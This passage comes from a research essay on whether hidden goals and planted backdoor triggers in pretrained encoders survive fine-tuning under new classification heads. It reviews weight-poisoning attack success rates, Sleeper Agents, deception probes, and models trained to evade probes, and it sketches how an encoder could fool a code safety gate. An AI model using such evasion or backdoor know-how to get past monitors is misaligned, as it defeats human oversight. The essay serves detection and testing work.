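Changing fewer weights doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. On a bidirectional encoder with a classification head, LoRA trained about 8 million parameters besides the head, compared with 396 million for full fine-tuning. At the learning rates the team had fixed in advance, LoRA's balanced accuracy was 63.8% on a test built around synthetic jailbreak attempts, compared with 69.6% for full fine-tuning. LoRA should have done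 better on such unfamiliar prompts if training fewer weights protected the useful features.

The learning rates may explain LoRA's deficit, which disappeared on familiar prompts when Alderete and colleagues tuned both methods in the same way. Training a small number of weights can also change the hidden states a lot if each weight changes enough. The team didn't test a frozen encoder, so their results don't show how linear probing would have compared.

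### Kept, but no longer used

We can't tell from accuracy alone whether full fine-tuning has destroyed a feature or only stopped using it. To distinguish the two, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small networks to predict sequences of symbols from an artificial process with two hidden variables. They then trained all the weights on a second task that depended on only one of the variables. They measured how well a linear probe could still recover the unused variable, how much the model's decisions depended on it, and how much of the variation in the hidden states it accounted for.

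After supervised training of a transformer, a probe recovered the part of this information that helps predict the next symbol almost as well as before (0.98 of the original level). But the unused variable's effect on the model's decisions fell to 0.15 of its original strength.

In some runs, the model answered with symbols created for the second task, which is the case closest to a new classification head. In these runs too, a probe recovered more than 0.9 of the original information, although the unused variable's share of the variation had fallen about a thousandfold.

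To erase information, the researchers had to train for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000, with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Even then, the model lost only information that it needed for neither the new task nor predicting the next symbol. In the spam example, weight decay would likewise slowly shrink the encoder's dialect feature, because no training message restores it.

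A tester could conclude that a leaning has gone when the feature behind it has only shrunk. In one calculation, Li, Zheng and colleagues reduced a feature to 3% of its size. An ordinary linear probe still explained 95% of the feature's variation, but a probe with a penalty on large weights explained only 14%, because using a small feature requires large weights.

Shrinking a feature does offer some protection if the developer later trains another head on the same encoder. The less variation a feature retained, the more steps a new linear head needed to learn to use it, with a rank correlation of −0.93. In extreme cases, a network that still encoded the feature was no more useful to the new head than an untrained network. A new head trained only briefly might therefore never learn to use a faint leaning.

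The team also compared three Qwen base models with their chat-trained versions, using similar artificial sequences. Probes recovered the hidden variables about equally well before and after chat training, and the share of variation they explained changed by at most 5 percentage points. Nobody has measured the size of these effects for natural text, where researchers don't know in advance which features a task ignores.

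### What full fine-tuning forgets

In the small linear model, training doesn't change the output for an input at right angles to the training data. In a real network, tasks share features, nearly all inputs overlap, and full fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new data doesn't cover. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, though some of it is temporary.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer to memorise two sets of fictional biographies, A and B. They then trained it only on new people, whose facts overlapped with those in set B. Its recall of set A collapsed. As this training continued, recall of A partly returned and then slowly declined, although the model never saw those biographies again.

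They explain this with a small model in which each fact's input combines a part shared by all facts with a part of its own, so any two inputs overlap by about the same amount, α. To a first approximation, every new fact pushes all the old hidden states in the same direction, as the formula for ΔB u predicts when x · u = α. This shift makes the model favour answers found among the new facts over those of set A. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, so training reverses it. The recovery depends on a normalisation step, present in transformers but not in the linear model, that keeps the hidden state at a fixed size.

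Smaller changes that differ from fact to fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues removed the common shift from the small model during the collapse, recall of A almost fully recovered. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update also restored recall of old facts.

If leanings behave like facts, a leaning that vanishes from the outputs soon after fine-tuning may only be hidden, and could return with further training on unrelated data. That assumption is very uncertain, because the experiments on probing and fine-tuning measured features, facts and accuracy, and nobody gave the networks a goal or tested for one. A goal might depend on many features working together, so damage to a few of them could disable it. Or it might be redundant enough to survive changes that would erase a single fact.

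The training that developers apply to commercial models usually causes only limited forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with the versions they were trained from, on 12 benchmarks. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, because in an average score, gains on some questions can hide losses on others. After correcting for lucky guesses, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, and the largest losses were often on questions about culture and general knowledge.

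In some of those losses, too, the model still had the knowledge. A model specialised for programming might answer a question about American presidents with code that contained the answer, and the automatic marking could miss it. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their measure can count a failure to bring out knowledge as a loss of it.

A narrow classifier may forget more than these models did, since training on its labels uses far fewer abilities. The classifier in *CLSGen*, for example, lost almost all of its ability to write. A developer can reduce this loss by mixing pretraining text into the new data, which *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found to be very effective in both base and chat models. But training on that text would use the encoder's old associations as well as its knowledge, so it would presumably help preserve both.

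Without such text, the model should forget least about inputs that share least with the labelled data, because training affects how it processes them least. Rare inputs are the obvious candidates, and someone who plants a trigger in a model has good reason to choose one.

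## Can a hidden goal survive under a new head, and can a probe find it?

Nobody seems to have given an encoder a hidden goal, fitted it with a new head and checked whether the goal affected the labels. The closest experiments use planted triggers. Researchers first act as an attacker and alter a pretrained model so that it reacts to a rare pattern in the input. They then act as a developer who downloads the model and retrains it on clean data for a new task. If the model still reacts to the pattern, retraining has failed to remove a behaviour that the new task never triggered.

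Like a latent goal, a trigger doesn't show up in ordinary tests, but it is easier to study because researchers know which inputs to try. However, attackers design triggers to survive retraining, which isn't true of a goal that arose by accident. A goal might also affect common inputs, and retraining on correct labels for those inputs would work against it. Survival rates for triggers are therefore closer to a worst case than to a prediction of how often latent goals would survive.

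### Triggers that outlast retraining

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered BERT and then trained all its weights on three ordinary tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting toxic posts and filtering spam. Rare words served as triggers that were meant to make the classifier answer "positive", "not toxic" or "not spam". The researchers inserted the trigger into texts from the opposite class and counted how many received the attacker's label.

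Their strongest method made the trigger work on 100% of the film reviews, 97% to 100% of the toxic posts and about 60% of the spam. The figures for an unaltered BERT were 4%, 7% and 0.4%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for the unaltered model, so a normal test would not have revealed the attack. The spam attack was less practical because, unless the attacker had the developer's own training data, it lowered the filter's F1 score from 99 to 69, which the developer would notice.

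Another test used the names of five technology companies as triggers. The classifier labelled every negative review that mentioned one as positive, and accuracy stayed at 92%. Favouring certain companies is much closer to an inherited leaning than reacting to nonsense words is.

Kurita and colleagues also worked out how one step of the developer's training affects a trigger. To a first approximation,

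change in L_trigger ≈ −η (∇L_trigger · ∇L_task)

where η is the step size, L_task is the error on the developer's labels, and L_trigger is low when the model reacts to the trigger as the attacker wanted. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step leaves the trigger alone. The trigger weakens only when the change that improves the labels also makes the triggered reaction worse. The expression would apply equally to a goal, with L_trigger replaced by a measure of how well the model serves it.

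The learning rate mattered a lot. Raising it from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the trigger's success on film reviews from 100% to 65% and lowered accuracy by about two points.

The attacker in these experiments knew roughly what the developer's task would be. *BadPre* (2021) drops that assumption and describes a developer who uses design B, with a new head of a few layers. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports that such triggers carried over to several tasks and worked in BERT, XLNet and BART.

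Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give detailed figures for this harder case in *Patronus*. They altered BERT with three published methods (NeuBA, POR-1 and POR-2) and fine-tuned each version on nine classification tasks. The tasks had different sets of classes, so each classifier needed its own head. The table shows how often the trigger worked on six of the tasks.

| Task | Unaltered BERT | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 |
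|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews | 8.0% | 75.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 9.3% | 11.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 30.9% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Spam (Enron emails) | 0.4% | 31.5% | 58.6% | 35.4% |
| Spam (Lingspam) | 4.1% | 40.9% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 34.8% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The first column is needed for comparison because inserting odd words sometimes confuses a clean classifier too. NeuBA's trigger had almost no effect on the classifier for long reviews, where it did only two points better than no trigger. Most of the POR triggers survived almost intact.

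The Enron emails were again the hardest target. Kurita and colleagues had suggested that the clues in spam, like repeated offers of easy money, are so strong that a trigger can't easily outweigh them. The Lingspam results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

BERT is a small, old model. *Patronus* also tested GPT-Neo, a causal language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and NeuBA's trigger worked 95% of the time on a Twitter dataset. GPT-Neo is still far smaller than the encoders that companies use today. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) argues that none of the earlier attacks could both keep a high success rate after fine-tuning and work on every task. The NeuBA column and the POR results on Enron support that criticism.

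### How much does freezing the encoder matter?

If a developer's training can remove a trigger only by overwriting it, methods that change fewer weights should leave more of it. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, using film reviews, three encoders and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence and an unusual grammatical structure. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three kinds of trigger. "Similar" means the attacker had only a comparable set of reviews, and "same" means they had the developer's own data.

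| Encoder | Attacker's data | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Similar | 71.3% | 93.0% |
| RoBERTa | Similar | 27.2% | 86.0% |
| LLaMA | Similar | 31.7% | 90.3% |
| BERT | Same | 70.4% | 98.7% |
| RoBERTa | Same | 50.5% | 99.3% |
| LLaMA | Same | 76.0% | 99.5% |

The trigger worked more often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning in every row. One of the widest gaps was for the fixed sentence in LLaMA. When the developer's data was new to the attacker, that sentence worked 14% of the time after full fine-tuning and 100% of the time after LoRA. But full fine-tuning did not reliably remove the trigger. When the attacker had the developer's data, the same sentence still worked 99.7% of the time after full fine-tuning.

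The grammatical trigger is harder to interpret than the other two because rewriting a review in an unusual structure can mislead even a clean classifier, and there is no clean baseline to subtract. The attacker planned for the same kind of task that the developer trained on, which makes it easier for the backdoor to survive than under a head for an unrelated task.

The closest evidence from language models on completely frozen encoders comes from *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023). It used prompt-tuning, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra vectors that the model processes along with the input. In one experiment with RoBERTa and news topics, the trigger faded under full fine-tuning as the number of training examples increased, but kept working at a high rate when the encoder was frozen.

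Freezing the encoder doesn't guarantee that a trigger works, though. The success rate exceeded 99% in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and attack. With the version of prompt-tuning that chooses between label words, which is closest to design C, it exceeded 99% in 20 of 24 tests. With the version that feeds the classification token's hidden state to a head, it did so in 19 of 48, and some rates were below 20%. The two versions faced different attacks, so this isn't a fair comparison of label words and heads.

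Some of the low rates also understate the attacker's control. Wei and colleagues counted a success whenever any of six triggers produced a wrong label. If all six push every message towards "not spam", harmless messages keep their correct label and only spam counts as a success. In one test on text messages, the overall rate was 21.6%, but the average of the rates for the two classes was 52.4%. About 13% of the messages in that collection are spam, so these figures imply that at least one of the six triggers got roughly 94% of the spam past the filter.

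*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* describes BadEncoder, an attack on image encoders. The attack's triggers had a high success rate in new classifiers built on a frozen encoder.

All these results concern models that somebody altered before the developer received them. *SCOUT* (2025) reports the opposite ranking when the poisoned examples are in the developer's own training data. Triggers were more successful after full fine-tuning than after LoRA, presumably because training more weights makes the model learn everything in the data more thoroughly, including the poison. A developer who distrusts both the encoder and the labels therefore can't guard against both just by choosing how many weights to train.

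### Why a new head doesn't disconnect a trigger

A trigger can control a head that didn't exist when the attacker altered the encoder, and *Patronus* reports measurements on BERT that explain how. In the altered model, different texts containing the same trigger had almost identical hidden states, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Adding the trigger to a text changed its hidden state almost completely, with a similarity of 0.08 between the two versions. In an unaltered BERT these figures were 0.65 and 0.97, so the inserted word barely changed the hidden state.

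Call the shared hidden state v. Whatever weights W and constants b the developer's training arrives at, the scores for every text with the trigger are close to

Wv + b

One class has the highest of these scores, so nearly every such text gets the same label. The attacker can't choose the label in advance, because it depends on the developer's head.

A goal would need more than this. Suppose an encoder has the goal of getting dangerous code past a safety gate. Nothing in a frozen encoder records which row of a new head means "pass", so the encoder can't select that label directly. It would have to make the hidden state for dangerous code resemble the one for safe code, which would mislead any head trained to tell them apart. Design C removes this obstacle because the encoder has already learned to use the words "safe" and "unsafe". In design B, training on the labels might connect the goal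 to the "pass" row. No experiment has tested any of these routes, but they suggest that a new head on a frozen encoder would hinder a goal more than a trigger.

Some hidden behaviours would lose their intended effect under a classification head. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a language model that reveals its confidential instructions when an input has a certain length. After fine-tuning on news classification, the model sorted news about as accurately as a model without the trigger (91.55% compared with 91.68%), but it still leaked its instructions about 40% of the time when triggered. This model could still write text. Under a classification head, the same internal reaction might survive, but it could at worst change the topic assigned to a news story.

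### Sleeper agents and simple probes

Hubinger and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), made the best-known attempt to remove hidden behaviour from chat models. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), they trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then misbehave. They then applied the standard safety methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The behaviour could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made them look safer in tests than they were.

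These models kept their language heads and wrote free text, so they provide evidence about design D. Their relevance to classifiers comes from what happened next. Anthropic researchers showed the same year that a very simple probe could tell when such a model was about to misbehave. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, describes and reuses the method. The researcher takes a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", records the model's hidden states when the answer is yes and when it is no, and subtracts one average from the other:

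d = mean hidden state for "yes" − mean hidden state for "no"

The score for any new input is d · h, where h is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Anthropic's probes reached an AUC above 0.99 without being trained on any examples of the trigger.

A classification head on a causal model would normally take its input at the end of the prompt too. If the signal also reaches the layer that the head uses, it is available even to a classifier that generates no text, though the classifier may not use it.

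Probes may not work this well in practice. The researchers deliberately trained a sharp switch between two kinds of behaviour, which may be unusually easy to detect. A goal that a model acquired gradually might be harder to find.

If the hidden behaviour is rare, even an accurate probe can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000,000 inputs activate the behaviour, and that a probe flags 99% of those inputs and 1% of the rest. It would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

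Probes have since worked in larger models. In 2025 work cited by Haralambiev, probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with AUCs from 0.96 to 0.999. Other work from that year showed that developers can train a model to hide its internal states from a probe, but only with access to the probe and training aimed at defeating it.

### What a chat model declines to say

A linear probe is built the same way as a service of design A, so research that recovers hidden information with probes also shows what a commercial head could detect.

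Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, looked for information that chat models usually refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They used three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. First they obtained numbers from each model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. They wanted to know what the model would answer, whether or not the answer was true.

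They then gave the model a harmless sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the country or occupation, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. From these hidden states they trained a linear probe to predict the jailbroken answers:

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

Each row of A is one hidden state, y contains the answers, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The harmless sentence contained no question about intelligence or drugs. For the average IQ of countries, the predictions still had a correlation above 0.8 with the answers in all three models. For occupations, the largest model's correlations were mostly around 0.7 and sometimes above 0.9, while the smaller models did worse.

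Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models, which don't refuse, and applied them unchanged to the chat models. For many questions about countries and occupations, these probes worked about as well as ones trained on the chat model itself. They did worse for political figures and invented names, where the original probes had often done poorly too. Chat training apparently taught the models not to answer but left much of the underlying information in the same place.

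Ghandeharioun and colleagues had reported a related finding in *Who's asking?* (2024), that harmful content can remain in a model's hidden states when its written reply is safe.

The argument for classification heads is that they bypass the character that writes the replies, but that means they also bypass its refusals. A chat model may decline to guess how intelligent a plumber is, while a head that screens job applicants takes the hidden state directly, and that state may contain the guess. If past hiring decisions followed the same stereotype, training will give the guess some weight. The developer would probably never find out, because most people would look only at the chat model's refusal.

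### Decodable, used, pursued

Shrivastava and Holtzman argue that the chat models actively use the information rather than just retaining it. To support this, they asked each model to compare up to 15,000 pairs, for instance which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, and turned the answers into a ranking. In the largest model, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with this ranking for two attributes of occupations, IQ and the percentage of women.

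I think this shows less than they claim. The model needed a jailbreak for these comparisons too, so they are hardly an everyday use of the information. They also report the best layer for each attribute. Above all, a correlation can't show that the ranking depends on the direction the probe found, because the probe and the comparisons might draw on separate traces of the same stereotype.

We can distinguish three claims about anything a probe finds. Information is decodable if a probe can predict it from the hidden states. The model uses that information if changing it would change the output. The model pursues a result if its outputs change in whatever way would bring that result about.

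With 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and 1,000 training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. To show that a goal can be decoded from the hidden states, the probe has to be accurate on new examples. That accuracy can still mislead if the new examples share words with the training examples, because the probe may be detecting the words rather than the goal.

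Researchers check for this with a control task. Suppose a probe sorts commands into dangerous and harmless, and the same 200 commands appear in both the training and test sentences. The researcher randomly labels each command red or blue and trains an identical probe to predict the label. If that probe scores 95%, it has memorised the commands, and a score of 97% for danger is little evidence that the model represents danger. If it scores 55%, the 97% is much stronger evidence.

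A control task doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe has found something real but the researcher has mislabeled it. A probe for a country's supposed average IQ might be picking up its wealth or its continent. Testing the probe only on countries in the same region with similar incomes would help to distinguish these explanations.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They can remove it by subtracting the hidden state's component along the probe's direction, as Fein and colleagues did with biases in reward models. If the outputs stay the same, the model wasn't using that direction, though it may have another copy of the information. If the outputs change, they should repeat the test with random directions, as Nadaf did, because any damage to the hidden state might have the same effect.

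Researchers can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations. Adding more of it should then change the outputs more, in the way the researchers predicted. Steering shows that the outputs can respond to the information, but not that ordinary inputs ever contain enough of it to matter. For example, adding ten times the natural amount tests a situation that may never occur.

With a linear head, the last step is simple enough to calculate. Let p be the probe's direction and w the head's weights, both with length 1. The information contributes

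(w · p)(p · h)

to the score. Suppose p · h is 5 units higher for inputs that have the feature than for inputs that don't, and that a score of zero means a probability of 50%. If w · p is 0.4, the feature raises the score by 2 and the probability to 88%. If w · p is 0.02, it raises the probability only to 52.5%. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, so 0.02 is roughly what we would expect if the head had nothing to do with the feature.

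This is an advantage of classification heads over models that write. A developer can quickly compute w · p for any suspicious direction, whereas the effect of the same direction on a written reply depends on hundreds of further steps. But w · p covers only the direction's effect in the head. If the information has already influenced other parts of the hidden state in earlier layers, researchers have to remove it or steer with it in those layers and run the rest of the network to measure that influence.

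Neither removing a direction nor adding it can establish that a model pursues a goal. If a model has a planted trigger, removing the trigger's direction would stop the reaction and adding it would cause the reaction, even though the model is only responding to a pattern. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* describes sleeper agents as pursuing malicious objectives, but a trained response to a trigger is not enough evidence for that.

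Evidence for a goal has to come from cases where the same goal calls for opposite labels. If researchers steer a safety gate towards the supposed goal of weakening AI oversight, it should pass more changes that weaken monitoring and block more changes that strengthen it.

A linear head can't produce these opposite effects by itself. Its weights are fixed, so adding a given amount of p to the last hidden state moves every input's score by the same amount in the same direction. If a classifier's labels depended on their consequences, the encoder would have to compute those consequences earlier in its single pass over the input. Nobody has reported a classifier that does this.

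### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. Li, Zheng and colleagues showed that a probe can miss a feature that has shrunk but not disappeared. The probe may also target the wrong feature. The yes-or-no method finds a direction related to danger or deceit, and it works if the model's hidden states encode that something is wrong.

In March 2026, Haralambiev reported that such probes reliably caught a model trained to be hostile without justification but mostly missed one trained to see its hostility as protecting the user. However, one of the probes also often flagged the unaltered model.

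Researchers at Anthropic had already raised a similar concern in 2025 about models that misbehave only in some contexts. They noted that looking for a model's hidden knowledge of its own misalignment may fail because that knowledge may not exist. The same problem applies to the safety gate whose encoder makes dangerous code resemble safe code. The head would return "safe", and a probe for deceit would find nothing, because the hidden state would contain no conflict between the code's behavior and its label.

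## How should such a service be built and tested?

Because a probe can miss problems in an encoder, a developer has to rely mainly on choosing the encoder well and testing the finished classifier's labels. The cheapest encoder is often the chat model the company already runs.

### Reusing a model that is already running

Filtering requests to a chat model with a second, smaller model is expensive. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises running costs by about 25%, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. The team looked for filters that reuse the larger model's computation, and trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to obtain information about biological weapons. The test included about 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get a harmful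 reply.

One method retrained only the large model's last layer, which added roughly 4% to the compute. This filter slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the large model's size. The other method used a linear probe to score every token of the prompt, and the filter used the highest running average of those scores. It added about 0.1% to the compute and matched a separate classifier about 2% of the large model's size. The compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential.

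The probe is design A. The retrained layer is a hybrid, because it completes a sentence with "harmful" or "not" through the language head (design C) while nearly all of the encoder stays frozen. On data like its training set, the retrained layer had a much higher loss than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model underneath helped it with unfamiliar prompts. Such inheritance is useful, but an unwanted leaning could reach the filter in the same way.

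Anthropic's follow-up comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and describes a two-stage filter for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe uses the hidden states of every layer while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

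In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to check everything with one large classifier. Over roughly 1,700 hours, attackers found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

The two stages complement each other partly because they make different mistakes. The probe's scores were less rank-correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. This is a good reason to build the second stage on a different encoder, but the second stage can correct only the probe's false alarms. If a leaning in the guarded model lowered the probe's scores for some kind of harmful exchange, those exchanges would never reach the second stage. Sending it a random 1% of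 the remaining traffic would help reveal such a gap and would increase its workload by less than a fifth.

Some recent heads use much more of the encoder. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* describes heads that summarise the tokens within each layer, combine the summaries across layers and classify the result. With a frozen 3-billion-parameter Llama, simple pooling reached an F1 score of 73.5 on a set of real chatbot prompts, some of them toxic. Learned weights for tokens and layers, about 100,000 parameters in total, raised the score to 80.5. An attention-based head with 35 million parameters reached 84.5, compared with 82.2 for a separate classifier with 780 million. When the researchers trained the largest head on a different safety dataset, it scored only 72.9 on the same kind of prompts.

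A head of this size is no longer limited to one direction in the last layer. It can use persona features from the middle layers, and a developer can't use a single dot product to check whether it relies on a suspicious direction. The extra accuracy may be worth this, but testing the labels becomes more important.

Choosing a small encoder to limit what the service inherits also has drawbacks. Alderete and colleagues compared their trained 400-million-parameter classifiers with Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a chat model about twenty times larger, which they gave instructions but didn't train. On familiar prompts, the small models scored 78.0% to 84.6% and the large one 76.8% to 78.9%. On the synthetic jailbreak test, the small models scored 54.5% to 69.6% and the large one 73.2% to 77.9%. On another set, the small models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2.0% to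 2.6% for the large one. The models differ in both size and training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Base model or chat model?

A developer who worries about personas might prefer a base model to avoid the effects of chat training. The best measurements of the drawbacks of this choice come from reward models.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 40 models, each an encoder with a scalar head, on the same preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. It chose the learning rate separately for each model. *RewardBench 2*, which introduced that benchmark's successor, ran a similar comparison with more data and reported the best of several training runs for each encoder. The table gives the scores out of 100.

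| Encoder | Test | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench, overall | 72.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench, safety | 64.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2, overall | 64.9 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2, safety | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | RewardBench 2, overall | 68.2 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | RewardBench 2, safety | 83.1 | 79.8 |

Chat encoders did better overall, but the Qwen chat model was worse on safety. The advantage may also be smaller for a spam filter, since chat training is more relevant to judging chat replies than to filtering spam.

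Most of the benefit may come from the first stage of chat training, in which a model learns from example replies. For Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama, Ahrabian and colleagues measured a score of 84.2 after that stage and 80.2 after the later stages, which use preferences and rewards. The later stages don't always lower the score, since on RewardBench 2 it went from 68.2 to 68.7.

The evidence for frozen encoders is more limited. *LLM Guardrails Probing*, a small project on Hugging Face, trained linear probes on English text to detect unsafe content. In English, the base version of Gemma 3 4B had an average F1 of 0.81 across the safe and unsafe classes, and the chat version had 0.79. In Russian, the base version scored 0.40 and the chat version 0.70.

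Chat training may not be the reason. The project used English data to pick the best layer for each model, choosing layer 34 for the base version and layer 16 for the chat version. For one Qwen base model, a probe at layer 26 ranked Russian texts better than one at layer 36 (0.85 compared with 0.75, where 1 is perfect). An older Gemma base model ranked Russian texts almost as well as the chat version did but still had a low F1 score, which suggests that its threshold was misplaced. The project's model list also gives the same download name for both versions of Gemma 3. Before rejecting a base model for a multilingual service, a developer should try earlier layers and set a threshold for each language.

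Developers also tend to set up base and chat encoders differently. In *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025), the base models receive the plain text and a randomly initialised head. The chat models receive an instruction to answer yes or no, and their new head starts with the language head's rows for those words. A chat model's habits of answering can therefore affect the label more directly. A fair comparison would use the same prompt and the same kind of starting head for both.

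Nobody has measured how the choice between a base model and a chat-trained one affects the dispositions a classifier inherits. A base model avoids any leanings that chat training adds, but it would still have the agency and communion leanings that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining.

### Swap the encoder and compare groups

The developer should begin testing by training the same head on a second encoder, with the same labels and procedure, and should repeat the training on each encoder with several random seeds. If classifiers built on different encoders differ more than classifiers built on the same encoder, the extra difference comes from the encoder.

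The best replacement is the suspect model's own parent, such as the official release that a third party later fine-tuned. An encoder from another family also differs in vocabulary, size and pretraining, so a disagreement would show that the choice of encoder matters, but not which classifier is wrong. If both encoders learned the same stereotype from web text, or the training labels contain it, the swap will show no difference. The developer therefore also needs to compare each classifier's output with correct labels.

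*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) shows that overall accuracy isn't enough for this comparison. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two leading reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 pairs of replies about either medicine or money, with the harmful reply in each pair marked as the better one. Before fine-tuning, neither model scored the harmful reply higher in any of 799 test pairs. Afterwards, the Llama-based models did so in 86% to 97% of the pairs from the seven subjects they hadn't been trained on, including law and home safety.

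Yet their overall scores on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to 79.0 and 78.5, still above the unaltered Qwen-based model's 77.9. Their scores on the benchmark's safety section fell by only 7 to 11 points. That section mostly tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a dangerous answer, while the new training had rewarded plausible bad advice. A tester therefore has to choose groups of cases that match the harm being tested for.

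Anthropic's probe is a milder example. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, 0.1%, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so a biologist would find it stricter.

### How many cases does a comparison need?

Suppose a classifier is wrong about one group 10% of the time with one encoder and 12% of the time with another. For a test at the 5% significance level that detects this difference 80% of the time, the number of cases per model is approximately

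n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.12, this gives about 3,800 independent cases per model in each group.

| Error rates | Cases per model in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 26% | about 90 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |

The first row matches the lender's affected applicants, so a large bias is easy to find once someone has identified the right group. A small bias in a rare group is much harder to find. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample would need about 380,000 applications to include 3,800 from the group, so the tester should look for its members deliberately. The cases also have to be independent. Inserting 95 names into each of 40 sentences produces 3,800 inputs but only 40 different situations.

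Testers can save a lot of work by comparing both classifiers on the same cases. If the second classifier alone is wrong on 3% of cases, the first alone is wrong on 1%, and the two agree on the rest, a shared set of about 780 cases is enough. If their errors are unrelated, the shared set still needs about 3,800.

Checking many groups increases the sample size needed. With ten groups and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is about 40% if the tests are independent. Testing each group at the 0.5% level corrects for this but raises the required sample size from 3,800 to about 6,500.

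### Look at the extreme scores

Group comparisons cover only the groups that testers thought to include. To find others, testers can run a large collection of unlabelled inputs through the classifier and read those with the highest and lowest scores. They can also list the inputs that the classifiers built on the two encoders rank most differently.

Very short inputs are also useful for testing. Christian and colleagues tested reward models on every token in the vocabulary, and the same search works on any classifier that returns a score. It would have found that Steed and colleagues' classifier marked the single word "gay" as toxic. To look for planted triggers, a tester can insert each token into an ordinary spam message and see which ones flip the label. For Llama's 128,256 tokens, at 10 milliseconds each, this takes about 21 minutes. Trying every ordered pair would take more than five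 years, so the method won't reliably find triggers longer than one token.

The spread of the scores can reveal a change that accuracy doesn't measure. Puri and Prakash's Llama-based model originally scored sound replies an average of 37 points higher than harmful ones. After the harmful training, it scored them about 3 points lower. After training on 1,000 harmless pairs that favoured the politer of two sound replies, it still scored sound replies higher than harmful ones, but only by 3 points. A collapse like this shows that someone has fine-tuned the model on something narrow, and the tester then has to find out what.

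### Put the language head back

In design A, testers can question the original chat model directly. In design B, if the model is open, the developer can put the original language head back on the trained encoder and ask the resulting model the usual open questions.

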